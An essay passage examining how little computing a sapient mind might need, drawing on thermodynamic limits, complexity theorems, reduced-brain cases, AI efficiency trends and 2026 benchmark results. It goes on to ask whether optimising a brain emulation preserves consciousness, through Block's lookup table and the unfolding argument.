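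Landauer's principle sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith used this number as a probable upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain, but it can't serve as a lower limit. Nobody knows the smallest number of bits that a thinking machine must erase, so we can't calculate the least energy that thinking requires.

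Sandberg cites a calculation by Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf in which a network of simple model neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. If the whole brain produces 10^11 spikes a second, it loses 10^11 bits a second, and erasing them would take only 3 × 10^-10 watts. (Sandberg's figure is 1.3 × 10^-10 because he assumes less energy per bit.) The brain uses almost 70 billion times as much power. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it applies only to a machine that copies the brain's small-scale activity. A program that worked directly with higher-level ideas might erase far fewer bits.

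A computer can also avoid erasing bits. An ordinary AND operation takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the operation loses information. A reversible computer keeps enough of a record to run every step backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that such a computer can carry out any computation, although it needs extra memory or time. Correcting errors still uses energy. Cooling the machine also reduces the energy needed to erase a bit, which at 3 kelvin is about a hundredth of what it is at body temperature.

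Two machines could therefore go through the same reasoning while erasing very different numbers of bits. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing each bit, but it doesn't set how many erasures a thought requires.

### Trading time for memory

Even with an exact definition of sapience, there would be no single minimum hardware. A program can save time by storing results it will need again, or save memory by recomputing them each time. A machine with less memory might therefore be enough if it were faster, and vice versa.

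A Turing machine with several tapes that takes t steps may fill about t cells of memory. Williams proved that another machine can get the same result using only about √(t log t) cells. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about six million cells instead of a trillion. The best previous method, from the 1970s, needed t/log t cells, or about 25 billion.

His method divides the computation into blocks of b steps. The result of the last block depends on a few stretches of tape that earlier blocks left behind. The new machine doesn't store those stretches. It recalculates them when it needs them, which means recalculating the still earlier blocks that they depend on, and so on back to the start. Done in the obvious way, this saves nothing, because the machine has to keep partial results at each of about t/b levels, and each result takes about b cells. In 2024 James Cook and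 Ian Mertz found a way for the levels to share the same memory. The total then falls to about

b + (t/b) log b,

which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

The method is extremely slow because, as Williams notes, part of the calculation for each block takes a number of steps exponential in b. In the trillion-step example, b is about six million, so the number of steps has around two million digits. It is an open question whether a faster method could save as much memory. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary computers, which can jump to any place in memory, unless the places they will use are easy to work out in advance.

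The method also doesn't reduce the amount of data the program needs at the start. Williams counts only working memory, and his machine can reread its input at any time. An emulation's list of synapse strengths would be part of that input, so the whole list would still take up storage.

The result is a reason to be less sure about any supposed minimum. Williams writes that researchers seem to have believed for decades that no such saving was possible, and some proved other theorems on that assumption. He adds that if he had found his argument before Cook and Mertz found their algorithm, people would probably have taken it as evidence that no such algorithm could exist.

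At the other extreme, a very slow machine can run any program if it has enough memory. Suppose a brain emulation needs 10^18 operations for each second of thought, and someone connects a 286 to an enormous disk. At 1.8 million additions a second, and ignoring the time to fetch data, the chip would need about 18,000 years to simulate one second. If the emulation works, it will eventually say everything the original person would have said.

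A minimum speed therefore makes sense only with a deadline, such as replying to a question within a minute. The definition of sapience doesn't include a deadline, and any choice would be partly arbitrary. Someone who took a week over each reply could still be sapient, though we usually expect a thinker to keep up with a conversation. Even with a fixed deadline, the answer would be a curve showing the least memory needed at each speed.

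### Tasks with no fastest program

Some tasks have no best possible program, so optimisation does not always lead to one, though people who say that a "sufficiently optimised" program could be sapient may imagine that it does. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his speed-up theorem. For any computable speed-up, however large, there is a task for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but a finite number of inputs.

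*Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on a computational complexity blog, describes a task for which any program taking t(n) steps can be replaced by another taking log t(n). A program that took 2^1,000 steps could be replaced by one that took 1,000, and that one by another that took about 10. This can't go on forever on the same input, because the number of steps can't keep falling. Each new program may be slower than the last on some inputs, and the inputs on which it is faster get longer with each replacement.

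Blum's task was also designed to be awkward. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) surveys the proofs, which work roughly as follows.

1. List all programs and give each one a time limit, with the longest limits for programs early in the list.
2. Define the task so that any program that finishes within its limit too often gets at least one answer wrong.
3. To calculate an answer, a program must run the programs on the list up to their limits. Those near the top take the most time.
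4. Each program on the list has to be wrong only once. After some point, the first hundred no longer affect the answers, so a program with a table of the early answers can skip them.
5. Another program, with a longer table, can skip the first thousand, and so on without end.

Nobody can work out in general how long the table must be, because nobody can tell in advance which programs on the list will ever affect an answer. Van Emde Boas reports that, for large enough speed-ups, no general method can turn each program for such a task into a faster one. He also mentions the common objection that a program is useless in practice if it becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10^1000.

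For tasks like this, even the computer's speed matters less. Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out that whatever program you run on a fast computer, another program finishes sooner on a slow one, at least for large enough inputs. They also prove that some tasks don't allow such speed-ups.

Practical tasks can also allow endless improvement. A commenter on *Favorite Theorems* gives the example of matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers and makes up most of the arithmetic in modern AI programs. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved that for every method in one important family, another in the family is slightly faster on large enough grids. The gains are much smaller than in Blum's examples.

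Nobody has shown that sapience is a task without a fastest program, and there is good reason to doubt that running a mind for an ordinary human lifetime is such a task. Someone who lives for 80 years receives a limited amount of information and gives a limited number of responses. On a particular computer, any program that handles every possible life of that length therefore has a maximum number of steps it might take. These maximums are whole numbers, which can't keep getting smaller forever, so at least one program has the smallest maximum. Limited memory also prevents endless improvement. Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that the ever faster programs in Blum's theorem are also ever larger, and only a finite number of programs are small enough to fit in a real machine's memory.

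Hutter (2000), in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*, avoids Blum's result in another way, by counting only programs that someone could prove correct. He constructs a single program that searches through possible proofs for faster and faster methods. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest method with a proof. The search could take far longer than any human life. It also needs a formal description of the task, which nobody has for sapience.

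## What do small brains and efficient AI programs show?

Nobody has proved how much computing sapience requires at minimum, but a working example can lower the upper bound on that minimum. If someone with half a cortex can reason, learn and plan as other adults do, a faithful simulation of that person's brain could too, and it would need less computing than a simulation of a whole brain. A program that did as well with even less would lower the bound further. The evidence comes from patients, birds and software, and its strength depends on how much less brain or computing each case actually uses and how closely its abilities match those of a human adult.

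### Half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy with a hemispherectomy, in which they remove one of the brain's two hemispheres, or remove part of it and disconnect the rest from the healthy side. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) describes four adults who had the operation at ages from three months to 20 years. All four had finished high school. The three who had lost the right hemisphere had an average IQ of about 94, compared with 99 for four healthy participants. Their verbal scores were close to normal, at 100 against 104, but their perceptual scores were lower, at 84 against 95. The woman who had lost her left hemisphere scored about as well as the other patients.

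The four patients chatted with the researchers and laughed at jokes, but all described some difficulty in everyday social life, such as having few friends. They also watched a short animated film in a scanner. Healthy people use one brain network to think about other people's beliefs and another to think about their pain, and both networks span the two hemispheres. The patients had surprisingly typical versions of both networks in their one remaining hemisphere.

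These four people are sapient by any reasonable standard, but many patients do worse. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an essay on claims about missing brain tissue, cites a follow-up in which only 5 of 24 adult patients had paid work. Epilepsy may have done much of the harm before surgery. According to *Hemihydranencephaly*, a case report on someone born with only one hemisphere, the cognitive performance of 71 children changed little after surgery.

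Recovery can also be slow and uneven. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who had surgery on the left side of the brain, which usually handles language, between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension returned to normal over three to eight years, but they still had trouble judging grammar and repeating words. Adults can do well too. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a "high-functioning" man six years after he had the operation as an adult because of a stroke.

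One hemisphere can therefore take over much of the work of two. The other hemisphere did contribute, since patients have some paralysis on the side of the body it used to control. A sapient program might not need to control a body, so this loss would matter less for a program than for the patients.

Removing half the cortex would only modestly reduce the computing needed to simulate the brain. The cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so half of it contains less than a tenth of the total. Even if the operation halved the computing needed, that reduction would be small compared with the uncertainty in Carlsmith's plausible estimates for the whole brain, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

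### Born without a cerebellum

The cerebellum is a better place to look for a large reduction in neurons. It has more than 50 billion of them, and a few people are born without a cerebellum. Some accounts describe these people as normal, which would suggest that thinking needs less than half of the brain's neurons.

Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call this a "neuromyth". They write that every well-studied case involved both movement problems, such as late walking or slurred speech, and cognitive problems, such as delayed language, low intelligence or poor results at school. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria*, a case study of one such patient, also notes that many people with the condition die early, most have some remnants of cerebellar tissue, and the data on survivors are few and inconsistent.

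Fiez and Stoodley compare the cerebellum to a supporting actor. Damage to it makes movement clumsy and disrupts the timing of speech, but doesn't cause paralysis or destroy language. They also suggest that the cerebellum helps the cortex learn from only a few attempts. If they are right, a simulated brain without a cerebellum might reason but learn poorly, and learning is part of sapience.

Some people learn to walk and talk without a cerebellum, which shows that a brain can have many of its usual abilities without most of its usual neurons. But estimates of the computing needed to simulate a brain depend mainly on synapses, and the cerebellum has a smaller share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons. Leaving it out of a simulation would therefore save less computing than the neuron count suggests.

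### The hydrocephalus cases

The most dramatic claims concern hydrocephalus, a condition in which fluid builds up inside the brain and presses the tissue against the skull. Forsdyke's *Long-term memory* (2014) describes some 600 patients whom the British paediatrician John Lorber scanned in the 1970s. Fluid filled 95 per cent of the skull in 60 of them, and half of those 60 reportedly had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student's brain might weigh 50 or 150 grams, compared with the usual 1.5 kilograms.

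If a person with a 150-gram brain could earn a mathematics degree, nine-tenths of the usual brain tissue would be unnecessary. Forsdyke concludes that memory doesn't depend on the amount of brain tissue, and he asks people to keep an open mind about whether the brain stores memories outside the body.

However, Lorber never published his data in a scientific journal. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* points out that nobody knows which IQ test the student took, or when, and summarises criticisms by the anthropologist John Hawks. Lorber claimed to have measured a layer of tissue a millimetre thick, but scanners in the 1970s could not do this reliably. He was also looking for unusual cases, so his patients were not a fair sample. And if half of the most severe cases had IQs above 100, then as a group they did as well as the general population, even though many of the other half were severely disabled.

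Forsdyke cites two later papers as independent confirmation. One, by a team in Brazil, included a scan of a symptom-free person with greatly enlarged fluid spaces, and Forsdyke reprinted the scan. The journal withdrew the Brazilian paper in 2016. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2016), the images did not come from the researchers' own laboratories, and the researchers had not credited the source.

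The other paper, *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007), describes a real patient, but his case doesn't support Lorber's claim. He was a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital because his left leg was weak. Scans showed enormously enlarged fluid-filled spaces in his brain. His IQ was 75 (84 verbal, 70 performance). Forsdyke calls this "low normal", but only about one person in twenty scores 75 or less. The man held a job and raised a family, so the case is still remarkable, and he may well count as sapient.

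It is also unclear how much of his brain he had lost. Feuillet told New Scientist that his team had not measured the volume, but that by eye the reduction looked like more than 50 to 75 per cent. A brain can shrink without losing the same proportion of its cells. In *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, a blog post about Forsdyke's argument, Neuroskeptic observes that in scans like these most of the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, seems to be intact. The missing tissue appears to be white matter, the long fibres that connect different areas, and even these may only be packed more tightly. Neuroskeptic found no detailed post-mortem study that could settle the question.

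Babies with hydranencephaly, whose cerebral hemispheres are missing, do far worse than people with hydrocephalus. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* describes them as profoundly disabled and finds no report of one with normal abilities. The contrast suggests that people with hydrocephalus do well when most of their cortex survives in compressed form. If so, simulating their brains might take nearly as much computing as simulating anyone else's.

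The essay adds that if people could think as well with a twentieth of their brain tissue, natural selection would probably have produced much smaller brains to save energy. This makes Lorber's strongest claim hard to believe.

### Ravens and parrots

Birds are better evidence that a small brain can do a lot, because researchers have counted their neurons. A raven's brain has about 2.2 billion, compared with an estimated 28 billion for a chimpanzee. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), Pika, Sima and colleagues gave eight hand-raised ravens an existing set of tests designed for apes. The ravens had to choose the larger of two amounts of food, find a treat under a cup after someone moved the cups, and work out which of two strings was unbroken. In the social tests, they followed a person's gaze and learned by watching someone open a box.

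The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans in the quantity tests and most of the social tests. They were slightly worse at understanding causes and using signals such as pointing, and clearly worse at keeping track of hidden food. They did as well at four months old as at 16 months.

The difference in neuron count between chimpanzees and ravens is smaller in the part of the brain that matters most here. Birds have no layered cortex, but they have a related structure called the pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives the ratio of neurons in the pallium to neurons in the cerebellum as 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds (which include ravens) and 0.26 in mammals. If we ignore the rest of the brain, about half of a raven's neurons are in its pallium and about a fifth of a chimpanzee's are in its cortex. The chimpanzee would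 then have about five times as many neurons as the raven in this part of the brain, compared with about thirteen times as many overall.

The tests don't measure everything that apes can do, which makes even a fivefold saving less impressive. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that children aged two and a half did better than apes on most of the social tests but not on the physical ones. Macaques and baboons do about as well as great apes overall. A test on which monkeys, apes and toddlers get similar scores can't show whether a raven has all the abilities of a chimpanzee, let alone those of an adult human. Pika and colleagues warn that some of the tasks measure only the beginnings of a skill. For example, following someone's gaze doesn't require understanding what they believe.

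Neuron numbers seem to matter among birds too. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to invent new behaviour. Birds show that evolution can produce a lot of ability in a light brain, which is an advantage for animals that fly. But no raven or parrot has learned algebra or planned a journey for next year, so their brains don't give an upper bound on what sapience requires.

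### Chess on a telephone

Software lets us compare more exactly how much computation a task takes, because people can run different programs on the same task. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million chess positions a second on special chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. The two never played each other, but Pocket Fritz's results in that tournament were at world-champion level. Chess programs for ordinary phones are now stronger still.

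Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how old a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He estimated that Stockfish could do it on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994. If he is right, home computers were fast enough to beat the champion three years before Deep Blue did, but lacked a good enough program. McCarthy and Yudkowsky believe something similar about sapience, and chess shows that sufficient hardware can exist before the software does.

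Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than a person. A strong chess network can have fewer than 50 million connection strengths, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. This doesn't show that anyone has made a sapient program that small. Chess has a few exact rules, and programmers can test a change by running thousands of games. Christiano thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it isn't clear how much better.

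### How fast the cost falls

Language models do a much wider range of tasks than chess programs, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly. Three estimates of how much it falls each year differ by a factor of up to 20.

| Estimate | How it measures performance | Yearly fall in training computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Predicting the next word in standard texts | About 3 times |
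| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Scores on many tests, combined into one scale | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Scher (2025) | Scores on an index of recent tests | 16 to 60 times |

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. This mostly measures improvements in a model's basic training on large amounts of text. It leaves out much of what developers do afterwards to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

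*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) includes those later improvements because it measures how well finished models do on tests. Few models have taken all the same tests, so Ho and colleagues jointly estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, which puts old and new models on one scale. The range of 1 to 50 means their data fit anything from almost no progress in efficiency to extremely fast progress.

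Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of performance, he picks out the models that reached it with less training than any before them, and measures how fast the training needed fell. He therefore tracks the most efficient models rather than typical ones. He also measures the training needed to catch up with a level that somebody has already reached, and catching up may be much easier than reaching that level first.

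Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose that a first model reaches some score after 10^25 FLOP of training, and a year later a small model matches it after 2 × 10^23, a fiftyfold reduction. If the small model learned from a larger one that took 10^26 FLOP to train, that figure leaves out most of the computing behind its success. Small models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use, because their developers tune them for the tests. I would therefore treat 60 as a record for catching up, and not as the rate at which the computation needed for minds in general is falling.

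All three estimates concern training, while the minimum for a sapient program concerns running it, and the computing needed for each can change separately. Training a language model takes computing roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of text, but the computing needed to produce each word depends mainly on the model's size. If a developer makes a model a tenth as large and trains it on ten times as much text, training takes about the same amount of computing, and producing each word takes about a tenth as much. However, a model that writes out pages of reasoning before it answers may need more computing to run than a larger one that answers at once.

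A more direct measure is how long the best AI performance takes to reach home computers. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in August 2025, put the delay at 6 to 12 months. A model running on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, could match the test scores that the best models had reached that long before. Epoch warned that the delay in practical usefulness may be longer, again because developers tune models for tests. The card is one generation newer than the one Byrnes thinks could run a human-level mind. The result makes his estimate a little easier to believe, but the models on the card matched earlier AI systems, not people.

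### Where the trend cannot lead

The rate of improvement has to fall at some point, though nobody can say when, so we can't simply extend these trends to conclude that a sapient program will fit on a watch. A sixtyfold improvement every year for ten years would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 × 10^17. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would then take about 17 million FLOP, which a 286 could do in roughly nine seconds. In that time the chip could barely read a few books, let alone learn everything the original model did.

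The trend also doesn't show how far the cost can fall. If someone finds a cheaper way to reach a certain score next year, we'll know that this year's best program cost more than the minimum, but not how much more. Even if the cost stopped falling, it might still be above the minimum, because people might have run out of ideas. The best general method of saving memory had stood for about fifty years before Williams's theorem improved on it.

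The minimum resources needed to get a particular score set a limit on the minimum needed for sapience only if every system that gets the score is sapient, or every sapient system could get it.

### What the strongest systems of 2026 add

The best AI systems now do expert work in mathematics. In July 2025, the best system scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another, unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors.

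The evidence from programming is similar. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the agents did all the engineering themselves.

These systems are artificial neural networks trained on text, code and feedback, and nothing in them corresponds to a particular neuron in anyone's head. Human brains helped to make them by producing much of what they learned from, but the systems run without simulating a brain. Brain emulation is therefore not necessary for expert mathematics or programming. Anyone who thinks it is necessary for sapience needs to identify some other part of sapience that requires it.

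People dispute whether these systems have general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that uses small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard supporting software. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps track of. OpenAI says Astra has saturated the test, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

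ARC Prize has good reason to be cautious. The test covers only one kind of ability, learning an unfamiliar game, whereas a person also has to get through years of work and relationships. How to interpret the gap between the two scores depends on the question. The 99.9 per cent figure is the right one for judging whether some program can do the task, because the supporting software is part of the program. It is less impressive as evidence that the model can cope with anything new, because the model had help from engineers who knew what kind of test was coming.

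Kirgis and colleagues found a weakness that tests with fixed answers may miss. The original researchers judged the agents' two finished projects and rejected both. Two projects are a very small sample, and human researchers often have work rejected too, but much of research is choosing what is worth doing and knowing when a result is sound.

Another objection, made by Landgrebe and Smith, is that models may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. They point out that leading models scored about 23 per cent on a programming test that used code unavailable to the public, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on an older public test. The new test was also harder, so earlier exposure explains only part of the gap. Nor can it explain a correct proof of something nobody had proved before, since there was no answer to memorise. The objection is stronger against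 small models' scores on familiar tests, on which the estimates of falling costs largely depend.

If Astra is sapient, the computing it runs on is an upper bound on the minimum needed for a sapient mind, and a simulated brain is no longer the only candidate for setting that bound. If it isn't, its results only put an upper bound on the computing needed for the tasks it can do. Astra can solve research problems in mathematics but may lack ordinary good judgement. This shows that a program can have some of the abilities that occur together in people without having the others, so the computing needed for one ability is a poor guide to the computing needed for the rest.

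## Does optimising a program preserve the mind it runs?

AI systems can now prove theorems without copying how a mathematician's brain works. A programmer could gradually move a brain emulation towards such a system by replacing each part of the brain's method with something that needs less computing. If the program's abilities stayed the same, it would by definition remain sapient. It might not remain conscious, because on many theories consciousness depends on a system's internal processes, which optimisation changes.

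Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the emulation is conscious to begin with, although Searle and Seth would doubt it.

### From an emulation to a new algorithm

The programmer first removes unnecessary detail by replacing the equations for each neuron's ion channels with a simpler model that fires at the same moments. Every neuron still has a counterpart that affects the same neighbours, so on Chalmers's view the simplified program probably has the same experiences.

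The programmer has to be careful about which code she treats as unnecessary. If she watched the program for a day and deleted everything it hadn't used, the result might repeat that day perfectly but fail at the first new question. It would then be little more than a recording, and no longer sapient.

Next, she stores results that the program needs repeatedly. When the simulated person looks at the same blank wall twice, a group of neurons in the visual cortex might receive the same signals while in the same state. The program can save the group's output the first time and reuse it the second. The rest of the simulated brain gets the same signals either way, but the second time, the neurons in the group do nothing. If part of the experience depends on their activity, that part is missing, although the simulated person will report seeing the wall as usual.

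She then replaces each group of 100 neurons with a formula that calculates the group's outputs from its inputs. The groups still affect one another as before, but they no longer contain neurons. Finally, she discards the groups too and writes a new algorithm that gives the same outputs as the whole program for every possible input, but need not use any part of the brain's method.

She would find it hard to check that the abilities were unchanged, because she could test only a sample of them. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing the word "father", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It fooled people in short conversations, but rarely for long if they tried to find its limits.

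### Block's lookup table

A programmer who stored every result in advance would have a table and a short program to search it. Block used such a machine to argue that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent, by which he means having thought or reason.

Block's machine holds an hour-long typed conversation. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types something, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin that way, picks one and prints the next line. In another version, the programmers choose a single reply to everything the judge could type at each point, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. They would also have to store each character's timing, since a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

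*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes Block's conclusion that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Block says that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

This doesn't mean an intelligent system has to work like a human brain. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. A new algorithm could therefore be as intelligent as the emulation it replaced, provided it wasn't too much like the table.

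The one-hour table isn't sapient, because it can't carry out a plan that takes a week. A table that covered every possible life would have all of an adult's abilities, so it would count as sapient if ability is all that matters. Anyone who shares Block's intuition about the table would have to add a condition about how the system works.

McDermott thinks the intuition is unreliable. Suppose scientists have a program that models a human mind, and an automatic tool rewrites it by fixed rules, without changing its outputs, until it is a table. Nobody wrote the table's replies, so the intelligence can't belong to a human author. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. He concludes that anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table with them too.

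McDermott is right that Block can't always credit the programmers. But his conclusion also requires that the rewriting preserved the mental states, and the rules guarantee only that it preserved the outputs. Many small changes can add up to a large one, even if nobody can identify the step that mattered. His argument is also mainly about intelligence. He assumes that a computational model could account for at least the mental properties that don't involve experience, so someone could accept his conclusion and still deny that the table feels anything.

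### How large would the table be?

Suppose the judge makes ten remarks of 50 characters each, using only the 26 letters and the space. There are

27^50 ≈ 4 × 10^71

possible first remarks. The machine's second reply depends on both of the judge's remarks so far, so the table needs 27^100, or about 10^143, entries for that reply alone. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. For the tenth reply, the table needs 27^500, or about 5 × 10^715, entries. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters a turn, and at that length the first reply alone needs this many.

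Most of these remarks are gibberish, but a person can respond to gibberish, so the table needs entries for it too. Leaving it out wouldn't shrink the table enough. Even if only two characters made sense at each point, there would be 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, possible sequences of ten remarks.

Nobody could ever build the table, because it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A brain can handle longer conversations without growing. Aaronson has used complexity theory to argue that the table's impossible size matters. Any program that fits in a real computer must compress the table by working out most of its replies from a much smaller store of facts and rules. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek to require that a program be of reasonable size as well as pass Turing's test.

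This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a real machine might pass a long, demanding test by lookup alone. It doesn't refute Block's claim that a system could, in principle, behave intelligently without being intelligent. It also leaves open how a program compresses. Optimising an emulation to use less memory will make it less like a lookup table, but the resulting method may still be very different from the brain's.

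### Removing the feedback

The brain's wiring is full of feedback loops, through which signals can return to affect the neurons they came from. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, people consciously see something only when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a quantity called φ, which is zero in any network without feedback, so it also implies that such a network is never conscious.

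A programmer can remove feedback without changing what a network does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Kanai and Ma, contains an example with two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if either the old x or the current input is 1, but not both, and otherwise becomes 0. The output is the new value of x. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the outputs are 0, 1 and 0.

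The two cells form a loop, because each affects the other. The programmer removes the loop by unfolding it, which means adding a new pair of cells for every step and calculating each pair from the one before. The outputs are the same, but signals now travel only forwards. Three steps take eight cells, including the starting pair, and 1,000 steps take 2,002.

Unfolding a brain in this way would be extremely wasteful. If the emulation updated its neurons 1,000 times a second, each second would need 1,000 layers of 86 billion neurons, and an 80-year life would need about 2.5 trillion layers. But networks without feedback aren't always so inefficient. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) notes that they are more efficient at recognising images than networks with feedback, and that researchers have built networks of both kinds that play Atari games better than people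 do.

Doerig and colleagues use unfolding to argue against every theory on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are connected. In paraphrase, their premises are:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on what people report about their experiences.
2. For any network with feedback, there is one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
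3. No experiment can distinguish the two networks unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some type of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

Suppose surgeons replaced the part of someone's brain that processes sound with an implant that had no feedback but sent the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say the rain sounded like music. If supporters of recurrent processing theory accept that she still hears it consciously, they give up the theory. If they insist that she doesn't, no report of hers could show they are wrong. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or unscientific.

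A programmer could also add consciousness, as integrated information theory measures it, without changing a system's behaviour. She could make φ as high as she liked by inserting a device with a very high φ into a network and following it with another that reverses its effect on the signals. Optimisation removes useless detours like this, so on this theory it would abolish the network's consciousness without anyone noticing from its behaviour.

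### Replies to the unfolding argument

Supporters of integrated information theory reply that the unfolding argument assumes what it is meant to prove. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about one such reply, explains that they would add "except for consciousness" to the argument's conclusions. Two networks with the same outputs are equivalent in everything behaviour can show, but that may not include consciousness. Supporters also think it is fair to use what we know about the inside of a human brain when comparing a person with a machine.

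Other critics reject the fourth premise. They argue that measurements of brain activity can help test theories of consciousness, and that almost every theory would be in trouble if they couldn't. Global workspace theory, for example, says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Doerig and colleagues show that a network without feedback can do this too, so unfolding doesn't threaten the theory. But Block's table gives the same outputs without sharing any information in this way. Supporters of the theory would therefore also have to judge two systems differently even though no conversation could tell them apart.

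Integrated information theory starts from axioms about what experience is like, and the evidence for those axioms is people's reports of their experience. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if a network with no experience would make the same reports, nobody can trust the reports, and the theory undermines its own axioms.

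This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to confirm the theory, but it doesn't show that the unfolded network is conscious. Whichever side is right, the programmer can't find out by asking the program, for the same reason that Joe's reports aren't evidence in Chalmers's thought experiment.

### Keeping the mechanism as well as the outputs

Kanai and Ma propose a stricter standard for saying that two systems have the same organisation. The systems must produce the same outputs, and interfering with a part of one must have the same effects on its internal states and outputs as interfering with the corresponding part of the other.

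If an engineer holds y at 1 in the two-cell machine, x will be 1 from the next step onwards. The unfolded version has no single cell that corresponds to y, so the engineer would have to hold a different cell at 1 in every later layer. A table of outputs might have no such cells. All three systems behave identically when left alone, but only the original has the loop's internal organisation. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting component like y matters for consciousness. If it does, the unfolded version and the table could both lack an experience that the original had.

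By this standard, simplifying the ion channels might be harmless, while a completely new algorithm would probably fail. Replacing a group of 100 neurons with a formula is harder to judge. The formula keeps everything important if consciousness depends on how whole groups affect one another, but not if it depends on individual neurons. Kanai and Ma call this the grain problem and don't claim to have solved it.

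Kanai and Ma allow approximate matches, since even two biological brains differ in countless small ways. They assume that small changes in organisation cause only small changes in experience. If a rewrite changes the organisation by less than ε, it changes the experience by less than Lε, where L measures how sensitive experience is to organisation. Nobody knows how to measure ε or L for a brain.

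Even so, the formula shows why the programmer should compare every version with the original emulation, not only with the previous version. After 1,000 rewrites that each stay within the limit, the experience could have changed by almost 1,000Lε.

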